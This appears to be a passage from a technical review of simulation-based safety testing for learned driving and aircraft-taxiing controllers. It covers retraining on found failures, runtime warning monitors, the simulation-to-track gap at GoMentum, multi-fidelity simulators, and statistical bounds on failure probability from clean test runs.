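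The experiment closest to counterexample-guided data augmentation is in the appendix to the full version of the paper. Fremont and colleagues took the network with the 82% success rate, enlarged its training and validation sets by 20%, and trained it for another 20 passes. They did this with extra pictures from each of three sources. The table shows all the networks in the study.

| Training pictures | Met the relaxed requirement | Left the runway |
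|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random from the broad scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, specialised scenario | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random set plus 20% more random pictures | 85% | not reported |
| Random set plus 20% from the cross-entropy distribution | 82% | not reported |
| Random set plus 20% from 1,350–1,550 m | 73% | not reported |

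Retraining on extra random pictures improved the aircraft's performance. Pictures from the distribution that the cross-entropy method had learned made no difference, and pictures of the crossing made performance considerably worse. Here, random pictures were more useful than pictures chosen for their difficulty. The 2018 study lacked this control with random pictures.

Pictures from the 200 m around the crossing made up 25% of both the enlarged set and the specialised set, so their share can't explain why the last network did worse than the specialised one, which performed best. The specialised network had a new training set, and its training was monitored on validation pictures from the broad scenario. The last network continued from an earlier one, and its validation set was also weighted towards the crossing, which may have favoured a version that did worse everywhere else. The last network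 may also have come from an unlucky training run.

The extra pictures came from places where the aircraft tended to fail, but nobody checked whether the network got each one wrong, so the experiment did not strictly test retraining on counterexamples. Many of the pictures also show a stretch without visible markings, where a single picture may contain too little information to estimate the offset.

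Resampling the whole scenario accounted for about 27 points of the gain from 55% to 86%. The specialised scenario, which used what the search had revealed, added 3 or 4 points. Adding more random images added almost as many, but required a larger training set. Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. They ran the cycle only once, and suggest more rounds, more data and a more complex network.

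### A second taxiing network

Taxiing became a common test problem for controllers that use camera images. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) searched for failures of a much smaller network, whose input is a runway image of only 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) tried to prove that a taxiing aircraft stays on the runway.

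*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), a study from the University of Southern California, supports retraining on failures more strongly. The team used a different TaxiNet network, also in X-Plane, and looked for starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway within 10 seconds. They rendered one picture for each of about a million states, recorded the resulting steering command, and trained a second neural network to work backwards from the runway's edge to the states that lead there. This took about 15 hours, whereas simulating a million drives would have taken an estimated 70 days. The result is approximate because the second network can also be wrong.

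They then took pictures from the unsafe states on one runway, added them to the original training set, and retrained the taxiing network. The set of unsafe states shrank by 20%. On a runway at another airport, the average error of the network's estimates fell by 10% over 125 random drives. However, from some starting states on that runway, the retrained network did worse than the old one, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting. It also failed where another runway joined from the right, which none of the added pictures showed. They compared the retrained network only with the original, so they did not test whether adding the same number of ordinary pictures would have helped as much.

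This network also had different weaknesses. The aircraft's shadow in the evening pictures had little effect, and neither did clouds, probably because the system averages neighbouring pixels before the network receives the picture. From some starting states the aircraft did better at night than in the morning. In daylight the network mistook a stripe at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered towards it, while at night the stripe was too dark to see. The shadow problem was therefore specific to one trained network, so an engineer who retrains or replaces the network can't assume that the old list of failures still applies.

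Chakraborty and colleagues found that the size of the network's errors poorly predicted which states were unsafe, and changing the error threshold did not fix this. An engineer who selects retraining images by error size alone will therefore include harmless ones and miss dangerous ones.

### Using the failures as a warning

To help the aircraft recognise the conditions in which it still failed after retraining, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from safe and unsafe states. Whenever the classifier flagged a picture during taxiing, the aircraft slowed down by 0.01 m/s. This cut the share of unsafe starting states from 25.75% to 14.83%, a larger reduction than retraining had achieved.

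Part of the reduction may only reflect aircraft rolling off the edge later. The system processes 25 pictures a second, so an aircraft travelling at 5 m/s needs 20 seconds of continuous warnings to stop. If the calculation covers 10 seconds, as it did for the original network, an aircraft that rolls off the edge after 15 seconds counts as safe.

Their classifier uses the same camera picture as the network it monitors. Torfah and colleagues recommend using other information where possible, such as the weather and the time of day, because the camera and the network are the parts in doubt. In their approach, VerifAI simulates many runs and labels short sections of each by whether the aircraft will soon deviate too far. A learning algorithm trains a monitor on these sections, and the monitor can hand control to a human or a more trustworthy system before the deviation occurs. Collins Aerospace,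 with support from DARPA's programme, demonstrated a related safeguard on Boeing's taxiing platform. When a learned component had a simulated defect, the monitoring system intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

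## Do failures found in simulation also happen on the road?

The taxiing study found failures and tested repairs in a flight simulator. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, also searched for failures in simulation, but then repeated selected tests with a real car at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in Concord, California. For the simulation, they built a digital twin (a three-dimensional copy) of part of the site from lidar scans and tens of thousands of photographs. The simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln, both ran the Apollo driving software.

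### A hesitating pedestrian

In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses its path at 1 m/s, stops and walks on. A Scenic program varied three numbers: how long after the car the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds), how far he walks before he stops (4 to 7 m), and how long he stops (1 to 3 seconds). The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m ahead of the car's centre, so this requires 40 cm between the bumper and the pedestrian's centre, but about 1.5 m at the car's side.

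VerifAI sampled 1,294 cases, and about 2% of them violated the requirement. Each case was defined by only three numbers, so the team could plot the results and pick cases by eye. Most of the unsafe cases lay in one cluster. Others had late starts, which the track equipment could not reproduce well, so the team left them out. The team chose two unsafe cases from the cluster (F1 and F2), three "marginal" cases that were safe but had unsafe neighbours (M1 to M3), and two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones (S1 and S2).

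On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a platform. The team completed 23 runs.

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Track runs | Violations on the track | Smallest distances on the track (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 4 | 2 | 2.06 to 6.19 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 4 | 3 | 1.58 to 3.24 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 2 | 0 | 7.20 to 7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 5 | 0 | 3.40 to 14.38 |
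| M3 | 5.85 | 3 | 1 | 1.94 to 6.36 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 3 | 0 | 2.79 to 8.50 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 2 | 0 | 6.36 to 9.00 |

The unsafe cases violated the requirement in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%), and the safe and marginal cases met it in 14 of 15 (93.3%). These are percentages of track runs, although the paper's summary describes them as percentages of test cases. If the simulation had no bearing on the track results and the runs were independent, the chance of at least five of the six violations occurring in the two unsafe cases would be less than 1%. Simulation therefore helped to pick dangerous tests, but how much it helped is far less certain, since 5 violations in 8 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 90%.

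M3 is the exception. Its simulated distance of 5.85 m was the second largest of the seven, yet the real car came within 1.94 m of the dummy in one run. The robustness value did not indicate this risk, but the unsafe cases near M3 did, because a small error in the pedestrian's timing could turn M3 into one of them. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that engineers choosing "safe" cases for the track should check the surrounding cases as well as the margin.

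The track work took about eight people a whole day, half of it for setting up the equipment.

### What went wrong on the track

Only one of the six violations was a collision. In the first run of F1, the car braked, then crept forward several times while the dummy hesitated, and finally hit it. Fremont and colleagues concluded from the recorded data that Apollo's perception had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. They attributed another violation to Apollo's prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, the planner kept switching between giving way and going first.

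They diagnosed the causes of violations only in the track runs. The simulated car may have come too close for other reasons, so a violation in both tests doesn't show that the same defect caused both. Only one violation came from perception, so the study provides very little evidence about whether failures of learned perception in particular carry over from simulation to the track.

### How far apart were the traces?

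To measure the gap, the team took the pedestrian's actual timing from recorded track runs, entered it into the simulator and ran each test five more times. This removed most of the error from the track equipment. The team then used two measures to compare the car's simulated and real movements for the four track runs that had accurate GPS logs.

The Skorokhod distance is the largest deviation between two traces, in space or in time. Two traces that differ by 1 m at a single moment, or by a constant delay of 1 second, have a distance of 1. Dynamic time warping aligns the traces and averages the deviation over the whole drive, so a difference at a single moment has little effect on the result.

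| Comparison | Skorokhod distance | Dynamic time warping |
|---|---|---|
| Track run and its simulations | 5.1 to 10.9 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Repeated simulations with each other | 1.1 to 3.7 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The simulated and real drives were similar on average but differed a lot at their worst moments, which are the ones that matter for safety. If the Skorokhod distance between them were small, a safety guarantee could carry over from the simulator to the road. For example, if the real car never strayed more than 1 m from its simulated position, a simulated clearance of 3.5 m would ensure 2.5 m in reality. With a deviation of 5 m, ensuring the same 2.5 m would take a simulated clearance of 7.5 m, and all seven cases showed less than 6 m.

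### Where the differences come from

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in tests of driving systems. Of these, 84 dealt only with perception and 51 only with the traffic scenario, while 21 dealt with the vehicle's actuators and 15 with the behaviour of road users. These counts show how often researchers study each source of the gap, not how much each contributes to it. In the GoMentum study, several sources acted at once, and their effects can only partly be separated.

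Rendered sensor data is the hardest to assess. The simulated lidar may return fewer points per scan than the real one, and Fremont and colleagues note that even small rendering details could change what Apollo perceives, though they did not measure this effect.

The vehicle dynamics differed between the simulator and the road. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly. The starting position also differed a little, because Apollo would not drive from the intended spot in the simulator.

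This test barely covered the behaviour of other road users, because a dummy on a platform follows the same script in simulation and in reality. A real pedestrian who sees a car approaching slowly may jump back or wave it through. Of the studies in the review, 50 deal with making simulated traffic realistic and 12 with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, but only one measures the gap between simulation and reality by comparing how people behave in a real vehicle and in virtual reality.

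Timing mattered in two ways. The platform could not start the dummy automatically at a set distance or time, so somebody watched a countdown and started it by hand. A car moving at 5 m/s covers 2.5 m in half a second, so starting the dummy half a second late shifts the encounter by the full safety threshold. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which changes how old its information is when it acts. Nascimento and colleagues injected errors and found that such delays make collisions more likely. The review found two studies that model the timing of the computing hardware.

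Finally, the same simulation can give different results when it is repeated, which testers call flakiness. The five repeated simulations at GoMentum differed from each other by up to 3.7 on the Skorokhod measure. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues don't count flakiness as part of the reality gap, but it makes the gap harder to measure and distorts the search. If a scene fails in 30% of runs, it takes seven runs to have a better than 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. A falsifier that runs every scene once will miss many such scenes, and those it catches will usually pass when repeated. Some simulated failures would therefore disappear on the track even if the simulator were perfect. Fremont and colleagues suggest preferring test cases whose results vary little, since these are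 more likely to reproduce.

### Streets rebuilt from recordings

Building a simulator from recorded drives can make its camera images more realistic. In neural rendering, a program adjusts a model of the street until the model reproduces the recorded images from the original camera positions. The model can be a neural network (a neural radiance field) or a cloud of soft, coloured blobs (Gaussian splatting). It can then draw the street from new positions, so the car under test can steer and receive images from its new position. Seyam and colleagues tested their retrained planners in NeuroNCAP, a simulator of this kind.

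Images reconstructed from a recorded drive show real road surfaces and buildings, but the recording covers the street only from the original car's path. A swerve or near miss moves the simulated camera off that path, so the model has to generate views that were never recorded. The images may therefore be least reliable in the most important tests.

Lambertenghi and colleagues found only six studies that use neural rendering to reduce the gap between simulation and the road, compared with 14 that use diffusion models. They classify neurally rendered images as synthetic even though the rendering model is trained on real images, and they note that real content in a test does not show that the car behaves as it would on the road. Researchers rarely check the car's behavior directly. Of the 235 studies, 107 compare sensor data or perception results, but only 34 report a safety outcome such as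 a collision rate.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

A steering network may give the same angle for a photograph and its synthetic version, but rely on the lane markings in the photograph and the skyline in the synthetic image. A simulated test with a different skyline would then reveal little about the real car. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, try to detect such cases by comparing the parts of the two images that the network relies on.

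For each picture, their program looks for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The places where the pixels have to change most form a "decisive map". The program averages the map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and the mismatch between the real picture's map $M_r$ and the synthetic picture's map $M_s$ is

$$D=\frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\big(M_r(p)-M_s(p)\big)^2.$$

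The experiment used 96 real street pictures from KITTI, synthetic counterparts from ten diffusion-based generators, and three networks, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the synthetic picture looked right and produced a similar output, but the decisive maps differed strongly. The program defines "right" and "strongly" by rank within the experiment, so the figure does not mean that one simulated picture in seven is misleading. It is slightly above the 13.5% expected if appearance and output were unrelated to the maps, so similar-looking pictures with similar outputs were no more likely than others to have matching maps.

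Agreement between outputs was also a poor guide to picture quality. The drivable areas that the network found in the real and synthetic pictures overlapped by 45% on average. The generator with the highest average overlap, 58%, produced pictures so inaccurate that Safaei and colleagues classify that generator as failed.

A control experiment shows that the method can detect when a network steers for the wrong reason. The researchers trained one copy of the steering network to read the angle from a small patch added to the corner of the picture, and another copy to keep using the road. On 60 test pictures, both copies agreed equally well with the original network. The first copy's map was concentrated on the patch, at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and it differed from the original network's map about twice as much as the second copy's map did. A similar control did not work for the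 other two networks.

The maps are uncertain. When Safaei and colleagues computed them with a second standard method, the mismatches from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.87 for the drivable-area network but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. Generators trained to reduce the mismatch did no better than one trained without that aim.

A developer can't work out from a mismatch score what to repair in a simulator. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts the decisive map by type of object, using a second network that labels each pixel as road, sky, car and so on. Its score, also called C-DFF, is the mean squared difference between the average weights that each type receives in the real and the synthetic picture. The paper applies it to 2,126 pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, a synthetic copy of the same streets. For the steering network, terrain,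 walls and sky received more weight in the synthetic pictures than in the real ones, while traffic signs, trucks and buildings received less. A developer might start with how the simulator draws those objects.

Such a list may apply to only one source of images. Poles gained weight for the drivable-area and lane-line networks in this study but lost weight on average in the study with the ten generators. Neither study had a network drive a car. Testers need to know whether simulated failures are less likely to recur on the road when the maps differ, but that question is still open.

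### False alarms and missed failures

A simulator can produce failures that never occur in reality, so engineers waste time on defects of the simulator. It can also be unable to produce failures that do occur in reality. This gives engineers what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, and the failures may first appear on a public road.

The second error is also harder to discover. Repeating simulated failures on a track reveals false alarms, but finding missed failures requires testing scenes on the track that passed in simulation, and there are far more of those. In the GoMentum scenario, 98% of the simulated cases passed. Suppose the rates from the track applied to all of them, so that 6.7% of the passing scenes and 62.5% of the failing ones would fail in reality. Out of 1,000 scenes, about 65 would then fail on the track after passing in simulation, and about 12 would fail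 in both. The simulation would have missed about five of every six real failures, even though 93.3% of the scenes that passed in simulation would also pass on the track.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because 10 of the 15 runs used marginal cases, and the only violation was among them. The other five runs used cases well inside the safe region and had no violations. But even scenes that fail 45% of the time would produce no failures in five runs about one time in twenty, so the study is too small to show how often the simulator misses a failure.

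### Cheap and expensive simulators

In a larger experiment, Sorokin and colleagues measured both errors between two simulators. They ran each of 592 scenarios in a simple simulator and in a more detailed one, which takes more computation and stood in for reality. For the driving software Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator was CARLA, which generates lidar data for the perception software. The simple one supplied the true positions of obstacles and a simplified model of the car's motion. For FrenetiX, a planner that chooses the car's path, the detailed simulator was BeamNG.tech and the simple one was two-dimensional.

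The simulators agreed on whether a scenario failed in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on scenarios that passed, and both reported a failure in only 1.7%. The paper's error rates imply that at most about a quarter of the failures in either simulator also occurred in the other. A simulator that passed every scenario would have agreed with the high-compute simulator more often than the low-compute one did. The paper's text says that the low-compute simulator mostly missed failures, but its error rates imply that false alarms were more common.

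SimFusion, the tool that Sorokin and colleagues built on these results, learns to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two simulators will agree. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, it uses the simulator that needs less compute, and otherwise the more compute-intensive one. The table shows the average number of failures per search, counting only those confirmed in the more compute-intensive simulator. The "Surrogate" column is for a search that replaces some simulations with a surrogate's predictions.

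| Scenario | Cheap only | Expensive only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (3 hours) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in (2.5 hours) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change (6 hours) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

A control experiment by Sorokin and colleagues suggests that mixing the two simulators contributed more to SimFusion's gain than the learned prediction, which they credit. SimFusion found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that chose between the simulators at random. On those figures, mixing accounted for roughly 70% of the gain over using the more compute-intensive simulator alone.

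SimFusion still misses failures. When a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator was rerun in the slower one, 20% of those with a crossing pedestrian and 16% of those for FrenetiX failed. Missing these is tolerable when searching for failures, because the tool finds others instead, but not when deciding which scenes are safe. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the confirmed failures would happen on a road, because they were confirmed in another simulator.

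Some testers keep only the failures that a second simulator confirms. This reduces false alarms, but if two simulators share as few failures as these pairs did, it also discards most of the failures found in either one, including any real ones that only one simulator can reproduce. A team with track time to check its candidates can tolerate some false alarms and would do better to keep all the failures found in either simulator.

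## What can be concluded when the search finds no failure?

A team that keeps repairing the failures it finds may eventually run a search that finds none. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) ask whether the system is then safe, or at least probably safe. They point out that falsification tools are kept out of certification because they can't guarantee either. What a search without failures shows depends mainly on how the search program chose the runs.

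### Clean runs drawn at random

If a car fails in a fraction $p$ of all scenes, the chance that $n$ independent random runs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure probability were above this bound, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Simulated time at 30 seconds per run |
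|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01 | 2.5 hours |
| 4,000 | 0.00075 | 33 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 10 days |
| 3 million | 0.000001 | nearly 3 years |

The taxiing study used about 4,000 runs per network. If none had failed, the aircraft's true failure rate could still have been about one in 1,300 runs.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the quantity that such a test should estimate, the probability of failure per scenario:

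$$\theta=\int I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx.$$

Here $I(x)$ is 1 if the car fails in scene $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{Op}$ is the operational distribution, which describes how often each scene occurs in real use. The bound applies to $\theta$ only if the program draws its scenes independently from $\mathrm{Op}$ and the system does not change during testing. Four thousand scenes cut from ten long drives are not 4,000 independent draws, and the count of scenes must restart from zero if the software is updated partway through.

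A mismatch between the test and real use can make the bound badly wrong. Suppose a car fails in 1% of rainy night scenes and never in other scenes. If rainy night scenes make up 1% of the test, the failure probability in the test is 0.0001, and a test of 4,000 runs will find no failure about two times in three. In a city where rainy nights make up 20% of driving, the failure probability is 0.002, well above the bound of 0.00075. Zhao and colleagues note that the operational distribution is hard to estimate and changes with new roads and roadworks.

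When the conditions of use change, earlier runs still have some value as evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) combines them with new runs using a cautious form of Bayesian inference, assuming that the new conditions are probably no harder than the old ones. In its numerical example, 1,000 scenarios without a failure under the old conditions replace only about 120 under the new ones.

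### Clean runs chosen by a search

When a falsifier finds no failure, the result is not necessarily stronger evidence than the same number of random runs without a failure, because the search can move away from failures as well as towards them.

In the earlier example of the parked van, the cross-entropy method changed the distribution of the van's position from a mean of 30 m and a standard deviation of 10 m to 23 m and 3.3 m. Suppose the network also misses the pedestrian whenever the van stands at 55 m or beyond. Under the original distribution this happens in 0.6% of scenes, so 1,000 random runs would almost certainly include one. Under the refitted distribution, 55 m is almost ten standard deviations from the mean, so the search will almost never sample such a position. If it finds only near misses around 23 m, it can finish 1,000 runs without a failure. The formula then gives an upper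 bound of 0.3%, which is half the true failure rate under the original distribution.

Researchers who study fuzzing of ordinary software call this problem adaptive bias. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that it doesn't affect fuzzers that ignore feedback, and suggests borrowing corrections from ecology, where surveyors who find a rare animal also search nearby and must then adjust their population estimates. In *STADS* (2018), the bias was obvious in estimates of how many program paths a feedback-guided fuzzer would eventually reach, although it shrank over time. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later work showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs after feedback-guided fuzzing. Driving scenarios may behave differently from program paths, so these results don't give falsifiers a ready-made correction.

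The Halton sequence ignores feedback, but its points are fixed, so a clean result has no probability to calculate. Its first 16 runs never combine a value above 0.5 for the seventh feature with a value below 0.45 for the eighth. If the car fails in every scene with that combination and no others, it fails in 22.5% of the space, but all 16 runs pass and the formula gives an upper bound of 17%. A tester can instead run several copies of the sequence, each shifted by an independent random amount. Each copy then counts as one independent observation, however many runs it contains.

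### Testing again after retraining

Rerunning the old test scenes on a retrained network shows whether the repair worked on those scenes. If they were in the training data, the network may have learned only those scenes, so a clean result gives no bound for others. In the repeated retraining experiment, for example, the detector improved on the old kind of counterexample but still did badly on newly found ones.

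Testing on fresh scenes solves this problem, but repeating the test after each retraining creates another. A system that fails once in 1,000 scenes has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random runs. If a team retrains it ten times without making it any safer, and tests each version on 3,000 fresh scenes, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. A team that reports only the passing test would claim 95% confidence in a result that had a 40% chance of occurring by luck. The team should therefore decide in advance how many attempts it will make and use a stricter bound for each. With ten attempts, a 99.5% bound for each keeps the overall risk of a false claim at 5% or less, and requires about 5,300 clean runs per attempt instead of 3,000.

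### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a small failure probability by simulating dangerous scenes more often than they occur in use and giving each failure less weight. The program draws scenes from a distribution $q$ instead of $\mathrm{Op}$ and computes

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{\mathrm{Op}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the same weights but replaces $\mathrm{Op}$ with an estimate of how often the car will meet each scene.

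Suppose one scene in 1,000 has thick fog, and the car fails in 10% of foggy scenes and in no others, so the true failure probability is 0.0001. A tester runs 1,000 simulations, half of them in fog. Each foggy scene gets the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each clear scene gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If 50 of the 500 foggy runs fail, the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001. The standard error is about 14% of this value. Ordinary random sampling would need more than 500,000 runs for the same precision.

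Now suppose the car also fails in one in 2,000 clear scenes, because low sun blinds the camera. The true failure probability is then 0.0006. There is a 78% chance that none of the 500 clear runs contains this failure, in which case the tester still gets an estimate of about 0.0001 with a small standard error. Nothing in the results reveals the mistake, because the program computes the standard error from the same runs. If the clear runs include one such failure, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about 0.002, more than three times too high.

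If no run fails, the estimate is zero whatever the weights. The tester can still multiply the usual bound by the largest weight. In this example, that gives about $6/n$, which is weaker than the $3/n$ bound from ordinary random runs.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. For thresholds $r_1>r_2>\dots>r_k=0$ on the robustness value,

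$$P(\rho<0)=P(\rho<r_1)\,P(\rho<r_2\mid\rho<r_1)\cdots P(\rho<0\mid\rho<r_{k-1}).$$

The program first draws 1,000 scenes from the operational distribution and keeps the 100 with the lowest values. The highest of these 100 values becomes the first threshold. The program then makes small random changes to the 100 scenes until it again has 1,000 scenes below the threshold, using acceptance rules that preserve the operational distribution within that region. It repeats this until the threshold reaches zero. If a tenth of the scenes fall below the threshold at each of four levels, the failure probability is $0.1^4$, or 0.0001. This takes about 4,000 simulations, plus those spent on rejected changes, whereas 4,000 ordinary random runs would have a 33% chance of finding at least one such failure.

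*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research that involved practitioners, recommends a version of this method called subset simulation for rare driving failures. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but considered scenario spaces with many dimensions a key limitation. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that such sampling methods assume each simulation takes little computation. At a minute per run, the 4,000 simulations above take almost three days.

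Splitting works only if the scenes close to a failure are near misses. In the earlier example of a network that misses pedestrians below a certain brightness, scenes just above that brightness have ordinary robustness values. The program discards them at the first level and keeps, say, scenes in which the car approaches fast in daylight. Unless the first batch included a scene below that brightness, all later scenes are generated from daylight scenes, and the final estimate covers only failures at high speed.

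Part-X fits a surrogate in each region of the scene space and uses it to predict the robustness value where nobody has run a simulation. It classifies a region as safe if the predicted range lies entirely above zero, and as failing if the range lies entirely below zero. It also uses these predictions to estimate the share of the space that fails. Pedrielli and colleagues suggest using Part-X to evaluate the runs of other search tools as well. The estimated share equals the probability of failure only if all scenes are equally likely.

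The confidence also depends on the model's settings. *Active Sampling for Constrained Simulation-based Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2017) computes the chance that a scene passes from the predicted value and its standard deviation. With a predicted value of 1, the chance is 98% if the standard deviation is 0.5 and 84% if it is 1. The settings that determine the standard deviation are usually unknown, so the program must estimate them from the same runs.

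### Coverage as evidence

A tester can divide the scene space into cells and report how many the tests have reached, instead of estimating a probability. This helps find gaps, such as a test set with no rain at night. But Zhao and colleagues argue that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because that risk depends on how the tester drew the cells and on what happens in the untested parts of each one. In the taxiing study, the dangerous stretch near the crossing runway was about 150 m long. If the tester divides the runway into 400 m sections and runs one test at a random point in each, the test in the section containing this stretch misses it 62.5% of the time.

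More tests per cell give a real guarantee at a high price. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which

$$n_c\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

independent tests in a cell keep the measured success rate within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this requires about 18,400 tests. The paper claims the guarantee for every cell at once, but the formula covers only one cell. To cover 1,000 cells together, the tester has to divide $\delta$ by 1,000, which raises the requirement to about 53,000 tests per cell.

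*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) reduces the number of tests needed by assuming that a scene close to a passed one is less likely to fail. It assigns each passed test a neighbourhood, lowers the assumed chance of a hidden failure as more neighbouring tests pass, and calculates how many tests a target confidence requires. The assumption is sensible where behaviour changes gradually, but in the first braking study, two starts at the same speed and only 5 m apart led to a pass and a crash. The calculated confidence therefore depends on whether the assumed neighbourhoods are the right size.

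A tester can use coverage to estimate risk if they know how much real driving falls in each cell. If $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the share of real driving in cell $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the failure probability there, the overall failure probability is $\theta=\sum_i\theta_i\,\mathrm{Op}_i$.

These shares also determine whether spreading tests evenly across scenario types is a good way to find defects. Zhao and colleagues compare even spreading with random draws from real use, and find that either can leave the car safer. Suppose there are 1,000 tests, 100 scenario types, and a defect that causes failure in 10% of the scenes of one type. Even spreading puts ten tests into that type and misses the defect 35% of the time. If the type makes up 0.1% of driving, random draws miss the defect 90% of the time, so even spreading is better. If the type makes up 20% of driving, the defect is serious because the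 car meets those scenes often, and random draws are better because they almost never miss it.

The number of defects a team has fixed is a poor measure of safety, because many defects rarely cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.

### Does a longer search mean a safer system?

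Dreossi and colleagues took the growing search time over their retraining rounds as a sign of increasing assurance. Because they sampled at random, the search times can be used to estimate roughly how far the failure rate fell. The third round took about four times as long as the first, so if both collected similar numbers of counterexamples at the same speed, the rate had fallen to roughly a quarter of its original value. Reporting this rate with a confidence interval would be more useful than reporting search time, which also depends on the computer.

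After retraining, an active sampler can take longer to find a failure even if failures are no rarer. Retraining may remove the failures that this sampler finds easily and leave those it tends to miss. A different kind of search, or a batch of random runs, would help to show whether failures have become rarer or only harder for this sampler to find.

### ScenicProver

Knowing more about the system can reduce the number of simulations needed. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that combines simulation results with proofs about individual components of the system. It splits the system into components such as sensors, controller and brakes, rather than splitting a drive into stages as Yalcinkaya and colleagues did.

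The user gives each component a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee. For example, a radar's contract may promise a distance within 0.1 m of the true one, provided the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide. A trace satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption does not. ScenicProver then needs a lower bound on the probability that each contract holds, which can come from three kinds of evidence:

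- **Tests.** The program runs a fixed number of independent simulations and computes an exact confidence bound from the number that pass. If all of them pass, this is the zero-failure bound above. Fixing the number in advance prevents the user from stopping when the result looks good.
- **Proofs.** The user proves the contract in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A valid proof gives a probability of 1.
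- **Assumptions.** The user states a probability and a confidence, based for example on a manufacturer's specification.

To combine contracts that hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, ScenicProver uses $p_1+p_2-1$. This is the worst case, in which the two never fail in the same run. If the evidence is independent, the confidence levels multiply. A further rule, called weak merge, lets one contract cover some scenes and a second contract cover the rest:

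$$p=p_1\,P(A_1)+p_2\,\big(1-P(A_1)\big),$$

where $P(A_1)$ is the share of scenes that meet the first contract's assumption.

Vin and colleagues combined sensor guarantees with simulation to test an emergency brake that takes the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's estimate is guaranteed to be within 0.1 m of the truth for wide cars, and the laser's is guaranteed to be that accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the median must also be within 0.1 m of the truth, whatever the camera's estimate. Both conditions hold in 35% of scenes. ScenicProver counts these scenes as passes without simulating them and uses the whole eight-hour budget on the rest.

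| Part | Contract | Evidence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Distance always within 0.1 m of the truth | Sensor guarantees with a proof, and tests | 95.59% |
| Speedometer | Speed is exact | Assumption | 100% |
| Controller | Brakes fully when the estimated distance is too short | Proof | 100% |
| Brakes | Full braking slows the car by a set amount | Assumption | 99% |
| Whole car | Stays more than 5 m from the car ahead | Combination of the above | 94.59% |

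The last figure holds with 99.8% confidence. With the same budget but without the sensor guarantees, the bound was 91.55%. The version with guarantees needed only 15 minutes to improve on that bound.

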